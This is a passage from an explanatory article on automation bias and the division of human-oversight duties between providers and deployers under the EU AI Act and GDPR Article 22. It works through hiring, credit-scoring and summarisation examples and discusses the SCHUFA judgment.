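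The recruiter in the earlier example corrects 40% of the errors of a 90% accurate tool and overrides 5% of its correct scores. Suppose a stern warning makes her more willing to override but no better at telling errors from correct scores. If she now corrects 60% of the errors, signal detection theory predicts that she will override about 13% of the correct scores. For every 1,000 scores, she corrects 20 more errors but overrides about 70 more correct scores, so joint accuracy falls from 89.5% to about 85%. The warning does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about three and a half times as bad as a needless override.

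The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they reduce over-reliance, and lists harm to good decisions among the costs.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice, and other forcing designs | Several experiments, some with professionals; reduced over-reliance in some but not all | Rejection of good advice; frustration |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Five studies with 731 participants; no benefit where checking was hard | Explanations that merely sound convincing can increase over-reliance |
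| Accuracy notice with traffic light | One randomised trial with 72 physicians; better overall scores | A second automated system to defer to |
| Training about specific errors | Fewer commission errors among students, but no fewer omission errors; more checking in a hiring task | Staff time; possible distrust of good advice |
| Accountability | Fewer errors among students; no significant effect when imposed on pilots | Review by managers; defensive decisions |
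| Planted test cases | Mainly an analogy with baggage screening | Constant supply of realistic errors |
| Second person at the same screen | No benefit in the crew experiment | Up to twice the staff |
| General reminder to verify | No benefit in the crew experiment | Almost none |

If the aim were better decisions overall, the traffic light would move to first place, because it improved professionals' average scores in a randomised trial, while the forcing designs in the meal experiment barely changed overall accuracy. A second trial with genuine errors could change its ranking considerably.

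The measures at the top of the table also depend on the software. An employer can train its recruiters and review their decisions, but it can't easily hide a score until the recruiter has entered her own, or link each score to the relevant line of a CV, unless the tool's maker has built in those functions.

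## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable overseers and support them. In the hiring case, the software company is responsible for what the recruiter can see and do on her screen, while her employer is responsible for her training, authority and arguably her workload.

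### Article 14 paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. It requires only that effective oversight be possible, so a company that sells recruitment software could comply even if some of its customers never opened a CV. But a tool that showed the recruiter only a list of scores and an override button, with no CVs, would not allow effective oversight, because she could overrule it only by guessing. A complaints procedure that begins after a rejection is probably not enough by itself either, because oversight has to be possible during use.

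Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A company that knows its hiring tool ranks women lower should therefore fix the tool before relying on recruiters to correct the scores.

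Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure could hide a score until the recruiter has recorded her own view. The software company could also specify a check that only the employer can carry out, such as having a colleague read a random tenth of the rejected applications.

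Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, overseers must be able to:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
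- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Points (a) and (c) concern what the overseer knows about the system, and points (d) and (e) concern what she can do to it. Only point (b) concerns her own judgment. None of the five covers her caseload or what happens to her if she overrides the system, although both affect whether people defer to it.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because pairs of students who shared a screen in the flight simulator made as many errors as students who worked alone. The rule achieves little if one employee only countersigns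 what a colleague has already approved.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception therefore needs a legal basis, but it covers the settings where someone can lose their liberty because of a false match. Police who search recorded footage are still subject to a weaker safeguard in Article 26(10), which bars them from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. A single officer's confirmation might satisfy that rule, even if the officer had barely looked at the pictures.

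### What "remain aware" requires

Point (b) mentions only awareness of automation bias and does not oblige the provider to reduce it. A recruiter may know that people rely too much on scores and still rely on them because she has 48 seconds for each application.

Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other duty in EU law to make people aware of their own susceptibility to a cognitive bias, so they have no precedent for what such a duty involves. They look instead to proposals for reducing implicit racial and gender bias in American courts. These include on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that could reveal a pattern of biased decisions. Only the reminders, and perhaps the records, work by making people aware of bias, whereas a slower pace helps even when people aren't thinking about it.

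The drafting history does little to settle how much the provider has to do. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already named automation bias, but its recitals gave no examples. The European Parliament gave a fuller explanation in its opinion, but this was left out of the final recitals. As Laux and Ruschemeier recount, Parliament warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. Citing experiments, it added that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". To "overcome" automation bias, it called for safe design and meaningful oversight based on appropriate training.

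Overcoming a bias is a more ambitious aim than remaining aware of it. A lawyer could cite the opinion as evidence that lawmakers wanted real protection, but an opponent could reply that lawmakers had seen the stronger wording and did not use it. Negotiators also discussed moving a significant part of oversight to the organisations that use AI, but the final Article 14 does not do this.

### Risk management and instructions for use

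Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and revise their assessment using data collected after the system goes on sale. Since Article 14 names automation bias, a provider could hardly claim that the risk was unknown.

Article 9(5) also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, interprets this as an order of priority in which information and training are the last resort. On that view, a provider that could hide scores until the recruiter has made her own judgment should not rely only on a paragraph in the manual.

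Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. A provider of recruitment software can't control an employer's decision to halve its recruitment team, but it must still consider the context in which customers will presumably use the tool.

The other limit comes from awkward drafting. The provider must evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, but Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against risks that arise when people use the system as intended. A company could argue, not very convincingly, that approving scores unread is misuse, which it has to evaluate but does not have to prevent. But a recruiter who follows a ranking tool's advice is using it for its purpose, even when the advice is wrong, and Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated.

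Providers must also test their systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including effective human oversight. Article 9 does not expressly require tests with human overseers, but a provider probably could not show that oversight is effective without watching people use the system.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers enough information to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's capabilities, its limitations, and the oversight measures under Article 14. These instructions are the provider's main means of influencing how deployers use the system.

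### Whether a notice is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as only a duty to give notice of automation bias. The software company, for example, might just add one sentence to its login screen: "People tend to rely too much on automated scores."

Providers have some good arguments that they need only enable awareness of automation bias, not reduce it. Article 14(4)(b) requires them to enable that awareness only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, while Article 14(2) uses the stronger words "prevent or minimise" for the risks that oversight is supposed to address. A provider can inform a recruiter, but it cannot stop her from being tired or her manager from punishing overrides. A duty to reduce automation bias would also be hard to define while researchers still disagree about its causes and remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge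 that the weak wording may reflect this uncertainty. Since a breach can lead to a large fine, companies can fairly ask for a duty whose limits they know in advance.

Laux and Ruschemeier still argue that it matters whether overseers actually become aware of automation bias. In their view, Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider must find out whether its measures work. If awareness proves insufficient, they think the article requires proportionate measures against the bias itself, based on current research. The text gives this reading some support. Paragraph 4 expressly serves to implement the first three paragraphs, including the requirement of effective oversight, and the phrase "remain aware" suggests something more lasting than a message on the first day.

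The narrow reading seems plausible for point (b) alone but not for Article 14 as a whole. A notice might make the recruiter aware of the bias without making her oversight effective. In the crew experiment, neither an instruction to verify every directive nor a permanent "Verify" label clearly reduced errors. A company that relied on a one-sentence notice would have to explain why it expected better results. Courts have not had to decide between these readings, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

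A stricter reading also has a drawback. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider eager to comply might encourage overseers to override too often, for instance by displaying doubts about the system's output. The resulting mistakes would harm the employer, and some applicants would lose places they deserved. They suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to machines. A provider could instead try to minimise the expected harm from both kinds of error, but they think this would go beyond what point (b) requires.

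### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the AI Act lists the deployer's duties. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but does not mention automation bias.

An employer could meet parts of this duty fairly easily by appointing an experienced recruiter, sending her on a course and letting her change any score without a manager's signature. "Support" is vaguer and could mean technical help, a colleague to consult or enough time to read the files. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who holds the job but not whether that person can do it.

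Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports the hopes behind human oversight. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of organisational rules or any provision on how long oversight should last. Duration matters because, as Bainbridge warned, people cannot watch an uneventful display attentively for much more than half an hour. An employer could assign someone to watch one for an eight-hour shift without breaching any specific limit in Article 26.

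Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy", and added that providers and deployers do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. According to its recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

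This change weakens the general duty to train staff, but it does not alter Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary training. An employer that offered a voluntary webinar might comply with Article 4, but it would still breach Article 26(2) if it appointed the recruiter as overseer when she had skipped the webinar and did not understand the ranking tool.

### Duties that do not match the causes

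Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act puts the awareness duty on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the provider controls few of its causes beyond the interface and the instructions. They trace this mismatch to EU product safety law, which is the basis for much of the Act and mainly regulates whoever puts a product on the market. That approach works well for defects such as a faulty wire in a toaster, but the same ranking tool can be reasonably safe in one office and dangerous in another.

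Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. If lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name, an overseer's "necessary" competence, training and support should include whatever she needs to stay aware of it. On this reading, deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call this interpretation possible and plausible. Besides training, they mention forming more diverse teams and testing people's susceptibility to bias before appointing them.

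It seems reasonable to read Article 26 as covering automation bias in training, although lawmakers mentioned the bias elsewhere in the Act and left it out of this article. Deployers are also often schools, clinics or small firms, which may have less expertise than the companies that sell to them. But an employer deciding what training is "necessary" for overseeing a ranking tool has to ask what commonly goes wrong, and over-reliance is an obvious answer. This reading is less certain for workload, because giving a recruiter more time reduces the bias without necessarily making her more aware of it.

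The Act can also limit workload through the provider's instructions for use. Article 14(3)(b) allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to implement, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the software company's instructions state that a recruiter needs at least five minutes to check a score, an employer that allows 48 seconds is not following them. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The employer could therefore choose who checks the scores and when, but apparently could not skip the checks.

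This solution depends on the provider's willingness to write such an instruction. A tool that needs 25 hours of checking for every 300 applications is harder to sell than one whose manual recommends only "appropriate human review". The provider, which best understands how much checking its tool needs, may therefore have a commercial reason to withhold that information. The order of priority in Article 9 could discourage such withholding, but only if someone examines what the provider knew.

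### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change Article 14. The AI Act Service Desk labels every passage that the Omnibus altered, and Articles 9 and 14 have no such labels. The Omnibus's list of changes also does not include Articles 13 and 26.

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed these articles. For the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The delay does not affect Article 4, which is one of the Act's general provisions. According to the European Parliament's briefing, these have applied since 2 February 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the amendment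 as a broad pause in regulation.

A new Article 2(13) of the AI Act lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight, for certain Annex I products if other EU law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery has moved to a separate system, under which the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law. Hiring tools fall under Annex III, so neither change affects them.

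The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and guidance, and national authorities that were not yet in place. They argued that keeping the original date without these would have raised costs considerably. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. A software company complying in August 2026 would have had to decide for itself what effective oversight means, and might have had to redesign its product when a standard appeared.

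Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment mostly cosmetic, since it only gives Brussels more time. Someone more concerned about job applicants could object that the delay is too long. For another 16 months, the AI Act will not require employers to appoint a competent overseer for a tool that may be screening people out wrongly, although other laws still protect applicants.

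The case for delay is stronger for providers than for deployers. A provider may reasonably want to see a standard before redesigning an interface, but an employer does not need one to train a recruiter or give her time to read. Lawmakers could have kept the earlier date for Article 26(2) alone. This would have had some benefit, but a limited one, because even a well-trained recruiter can do little with a tool that does not explain its outputs.

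The transitional rules could lengthen the delay in practice. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore release its ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Most software needs updates, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

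### The ranking tool, step by step

Suppose a software company first sells a ranking tool in 2028 and an employer uses it to fill the post that drew 300 applicants. The tool is high-risk, as explained earlier, so all the duties apply.

The software company has to begin with the risks. A checklist by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues can help. They worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation rules into 94 checklist items and 488 questions (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). For Article 9, they ask which known risks may arise when people use the system as intended, and mention discrimination, unfair exclusion and opaque decisions. For this tool, the company should add the risk that recruiters will accept wrong scores or never open the files of low-ranked applicants.

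It then tests the tool with recruiters, including some applications whose scores it knows to be wrong. Suppose the tool is 90% accurate and the company decides beforehand that recruiters must correct at least 60% of the wrong scores and override no more than 5% of the right ones. Recruiters who just met both thresholds would improve on the tool, because the ratio of those two rates is 12 and a tool this accurate requires a ratio above 9. If they correct only 35% of the wrong scores, the company should look for a better design before it adds a warning. The Act does not prescribe these thresholds, and a company could choose lower ones if it could defend them.

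The table gives examples of how the company and the employer might provide for each ability in Article 14(4). Other measures could also comply.

| Ability | What the software company could build | What the employer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Accuracy figures by type of job; alerts when scores shift | Someone to investigate the alerts |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Scores that stay hidden until the recruiter records a view; test cases with feedback | Time for both, and training on typical errors |
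| (c) Interpret the output | Links from each score to the relevant lines of the CV | A recruiter who knows the job |
| (d) Override | An override that takes one click | Managers who accept reasonable overrides |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A button that suspends the ranking and lists applicants by date | Permission to press it |

The software company may find it difficult to provide links to the CV if its tool relies on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues warn that the makers of closed models give only limited information to the companies that build on them, which can leave the recruiter unable to oversee the tool properly. The software company is still responsible for compliance, and Article 25(4) requires it to agree in writing with its supplier on the information and technical access it needs. It can also run its own tests, such as removing one item from a CV to see how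 the score changes, which shows what influences the score but not why.

Next, the company writes the instructions for use. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the instructions cover the limitations of the data, because the layout or language of a CV can affect how well the tool works. If the company tested the tool mainly on English CVs, the recruiter needs to know that before trusting a low score for an applicant who wrote in Portuguese. The instructions should also state how long a proper check takes and recommend checking some low-ranked applications.

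The employer appoints the recruiter, makes sure she has the necessary training and gives her authority to override. It also has to decide how much time she gets. At five minutes per file, checking all 300 would take 25 hours. In four hours she can check 48, for example the 20 top-ranked applicants and 28 chosen at random from the other 280.

Suppose the tool has wrongly given low scores to 28 of those 280 people. Her random sample will contain about three of them on average. If she recognises 40% of the errors she sees, she will correct about one of the 28 and miss the other 27. The sample is more useful as a warning, because even one serious error in the 28 files she checks suggests that there are more in the remaining 252. A responsible employer would then pay for more checking or stop using the ranking for this post. If it did neither, it would be hard to argue that the recruiter had the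 "necessary support", although Article 26 sets no minimum number of hours.

The employer also has to tell the applicants that it is using the tool. If any of them already work for the employer, it must inform those workers and their representatives before it starts using the tool.

While the tool is in use, the employer must monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If an update suddenly lowered women's scores and the employer had reason to think this put their rights at risk, it would have to suspend the tool and inform the software company and the supervisory authority without undue delay. Six months may be too short to learn whether the recruiter was right to override the tool, since a new employee's performance often takes longer to judge. To find out, the employer would have to keep the records longer, as far as data protection law allows, and follow up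 some of the applicants whom the tool ranked low but the recruiter hired.

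## When a human in the loop changes the legal position

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so a software company has an incentive to argue that its tool only advises and that a person decides. A bank or an employer has a similar incentive under data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The argument rarely works under the AI Act, and it can work under data protection law only if the person actually makes the decision.

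### The exemption in Article 6(3)

An Annex III system is exempt under Article 6(3) only if it meets at least one of four conditions. The table quotes these conditions from the amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), and adds examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
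|---|---|---|
| (a) "a narrow procedural task" | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) "detect decision-making patterns or deviations" from earlier ones | Comparing completed eligibility checks with past ones for quality control | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
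| (d) "a preparatory task to an assessment" | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case at hand |

Condition (c) also requires that the system is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review".

A provider that meets one condition doesn't have to assess the risk separately. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the general rule that the system must not materially influence the outcome. Under Recital 53, a system satisfies this rule if it has no impact on the substance of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

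Most of the tools discussed so far could not use the exemption anyway, because a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Tools that rank job applicants or predict whether a prisoner will reoffend do this. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement about them. A system can also be high-risk because it profiles the people who make the decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

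The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must record the intended purpose, the condition it relies on and why the system does no profiling. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register the system in an EU database but reduced the information required. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the provider's assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But no authority has to approve the exemption in advance, so a wrongly exempted tool could be in use for years before anyone examined it.

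### Adding a person does not remove high-risk status

In its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose and a person at the end of the process does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular to treat that oversight as a reason a system is not high-risk.

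Human involvement can still be evidence that a system meets one of the four conditions. For example, if software only corrects the wording of an assessment that a clerk has already finished, her earlier work helps show that the software is improving a completed activity. But the European Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

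The draft also covers less direct ways around the rules. A company might split a ranking tool into one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It would also disregard a clause in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses if the company's advertising promotes those uses. An employer that turns an exempt document-sorting tool into one that ranks applicants may take on the provider's duties.

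The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. They are also still a draft. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum updated in July, lists the final version as still to come. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it did not appear to have done so by early December.

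### Summaries that nobody checks

A tool can influence a decision even if its provider means it only to support one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias therefore undermines the exemption. They give the example of condition (c), where a provider may intend a person to review the system's findings properly, but the reviewer may just accept them. They add that it is unclear how anyone could prove that a system had not influenced a human decision.

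The exemption also removes the Act's safeguard against this. If a provider wrongly assumes that users will think for themselves, its system falls outside the rules, and the provider has no duty under Article 14 to warn users about over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to address automation bias in the self-assessment before they can claim the exemption.

The Commission's draft, published after their paper, addresses part of this criticism. It requires review under condition (c) to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the system must flag each discrepancy and give the reviewer information about it. The draft also treats a specific recommendation as decisive, so a tool that advises an official to refuse a benefit could not count as preparatory, even if the official was free to disagree.

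Tools that summarise are harder to classify. In one of the Commission's examples, software condenses medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission would exempt this software because it only summarises and because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

Suppose the software leaves out an important diagnosis in 2 of every 100 files. A case handler who reads the reports will probably notice, but one who reads only the summaries will make an omission error, and a patient may lose a benefit because of it. The office probably bought the software to save reading time, so reading only the summaries may well be more common. The exemption then depends on behaviour that the provider cannot control and does not have to test.

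Another example is easier to defend. The Commission would exempt software that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, provided that the case handler is present and can check the summary. She has heard the conversation, so she can compare the summary with what was said.

There are good reasons to leave both tools outside the strict rules. People can over-rely on almost anything, including a search engine or a translation program, and the high-risk category would become enormous if the possibility of over-reliance were enough to put a tool in it. A provider also knows what it designed a tool to do, but often not how a customer's staff will use it. Still, a provider of summarising software could fairly cheaply give some case handlers summaries with missing facts and count how many of the omissions they notice. If they notice few, it is hard to argue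 that the summary does not influence the outcome.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", such as profiling, if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

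European privacy regulators said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by fabricating human involvement. An employee who confirms each result must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it remains unclear exactly how much involvement is required, and that an outsider can hardly prove who or what made a decision.

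The Court of Justice ruled on a related question on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no further action, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

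The Court of Justice considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The Court interpreted this term broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, since it was profiling by computer.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself had such an effect.

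The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The bank employee's involvement does not change this, because the Court found the automated decision earlier, in the calculation of the score. Her behaviour matters under the third condition, because it shows how much effect the score has.

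The Court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then not owe applicants the information that the GDPR guarantees for automated decisions, and the bank usually could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 still allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring gave SCHUFA the necessary authorisation.

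The judgment suggests that an official's signature on each decision is not enough. If a benefits office buys fraud scores from a company and its clerks refuse nearly every claimant with a high score, a court could treat the score as the decision by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because the Court's wording concerned contracts. The office would then need a law that authorises the practice and protects claimants. Police and prison systems such as VioGén, whose scores officers rarely changed, usually fall under a separate directive on law enforcement data, with its own rule on automated decisions.

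### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of a package on data and privacy law. The proposed text lists the circumstances in which a company may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also specifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A loan applicant would therefore no longer be able to argue that a bank's automated decision was unnecessary simply because a loan officer was available.

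The Digital Omnibus on AI was a separate bill and left the GDPR unchanged. The Commission's proposal for Article 22 kept the word "solely", so it would not settle how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

### A loan officer who follows the score

Suppose a loan officer decides on 1,000 consumer loan applications a year. Software scores each applicant on income and past payments, and her decision matches the score in 970 cases.

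The system is high-risk under the AI Act regardless of the number 970, and it would still be high-risk if the officer overrode half the scores. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and the European Commission includes scores meant to support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. The exemption does not apply because the software profiles applicants.

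Under the draft, a system's purpose can take it outside this entry, whatever the loan officer does. Software is excluded if it assesses only companies, mainly detects fraud, or only sets prices using a separate credit assessment. A system solely for special loans, such as those for holidays, is also excluded because the Commission does not regard these loans as essential services.

Under the GDPR, her behaviour may decide the matter, but the overall figure of 970 is not very informative. Both officers in the table agree with the score in 97% of cases.

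| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a low score whom she refuses | 196 of 200 (98%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Applicants with a high score whom she accepts | 774 of 800 (97%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Decisions that match the score | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |

Refusals are the most relevant figure under the SCHUFA judgment, because the finding in that case was that a low score almost always led to refusal. Officer A's record looks similar. Officer B lends to 30 of the 200 people with low scores, which suggests that she also considers something else. But she may still draw strongly on the score, and the Court set no refusal rate above which a lender does so.

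Officer A could also be the more careful of the two. Suppose she reads every applicant's bank statements and would have refused 190 of the 200 without seeing a score. The score then made little difference to her decisions. If she would have refused only 120, the score probably accounts for most of the other 76 refusals. Having her record a decision on a sample of applications before she sees the score seems a sensible way for the bank to measure how strongly she draws on it, but the Court did not consider a lender who checks carefully and still nearly always agrees with the score.

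Who calculates the score also matters. If it comes from an outside agency, the SCHUFA judgment applies directly, and the agency needs a legal basis for an automated decision. If the bank calculates its own score, the gap that concerned the Court is smaller, because the bank can explain both the score and the refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless read the judgment as a general test of whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to overrule it. On that reading, Officer A's refusals could be automated decisions wherever the score came from.

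Telling officers to override at least 10% of scores would make the bank's records look better but probably wouldn't improve its lending. A bank whose officers add little could instead treat the decisions as automated, if one of the exceptions applies, and offer a proper review to anyone who objects. Applicants may be better off this way than if an officer approves the computer's refusal in ten seconds and the bank then denies making an automated decision.

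### Why complying with Article 14 may not be enough

The AI Act and the GDPR have similar aims. In a 2021 joint opinion on the original AI Act proposal, the EU's data protection authorities said that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. This is plausible where overseers use their powers. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and the deployer have met their oversight duties and the overseer knows about automation bias.

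Article 14 concerns what the system enables a person to do, whereas Article 22 concerns how a decision about a particular applicant was made. The software company might give the loan officer clear explanations, a warning about over-reliance and a one-click override, and the bank might train her well and let her depart from any score. If she still refuses almost everyone with a low score because of that score, the oversight measures exist, but the score has determined the result. This would be true even if following the score were sensible because it predicts repayment better than she can.

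The AI Act can also apply where Article 22 of the GDPR does not. An officer who decides every case herself may take her decisions outside Article 22, but the scoring software remains high-risk and has to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. Some scores fall under the GDPR alone. Laux and Ruschemeier think that SCHUFA's own scoring system is unlikely to meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it.

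The two laws also assign responsibility differently. Under the AI Act, the software company is responsible for the tool's design, but under the GDPR the bank is normally the controller, the party responsible for how applicants' data is processed. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the two do not share this role without a specific contract, because a company that only supplies software has no influence over what the bank does with a particular person's data. So if a rejected applicant complains that nobody considered her case, the bank cannot defend itself by pointing out that the tool it bought complies with Article 14.

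## Proving and testing for automation bias under the AI Act

Suppose the rejected loan applicant complains to an authority that the software company never made loan officers aware of automation bias. If Article 14(4)(b) requires only a notice, the authority can settle the matter by reading the login screen and the manual. If the officers actually have to be aware of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue, the authority needs evidence about their state of mind.

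Courts often have to establish what someone was thinking, for example whether a defendant intended a crime. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the bias itself could be evidence of a breach, because awareness is meant to reduce it. But people can be aware of the bias and still show it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on language models and still followed planted errors. And a conscientious officer who has never heard of automation bias may check every score. Evidence of bias is therefore a better indicator of whether oversight works than of what the overseer knew, and an authority might find it easier to rely on the general requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1).

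### Why one decision proves little

A complaint usually concerns one decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced the outcome. Suppose an attentive recruiter accepts 60% of a tool's wrong scores and an inattentive one accepts 95%. The inattentive recruiter is only about 1.6 times as likely as the attentive one to accept a given wrong score, so one accepted error is weak evidence of inattention. Accepting ten wrong scores in a row is stronger evidence, because the inattentive recruiter is about 99 times as likely to do so. But if the tool is 90% accurate, finding ten wrong scores means checking about 100.

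An authority could instead test the recruiter in an experiment that recreates the working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. A standardised test of susceptibility to automation bias would be cheaper, but they are cautious about its value as evidence. They compare it to the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour.

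### When the right answer is disputed

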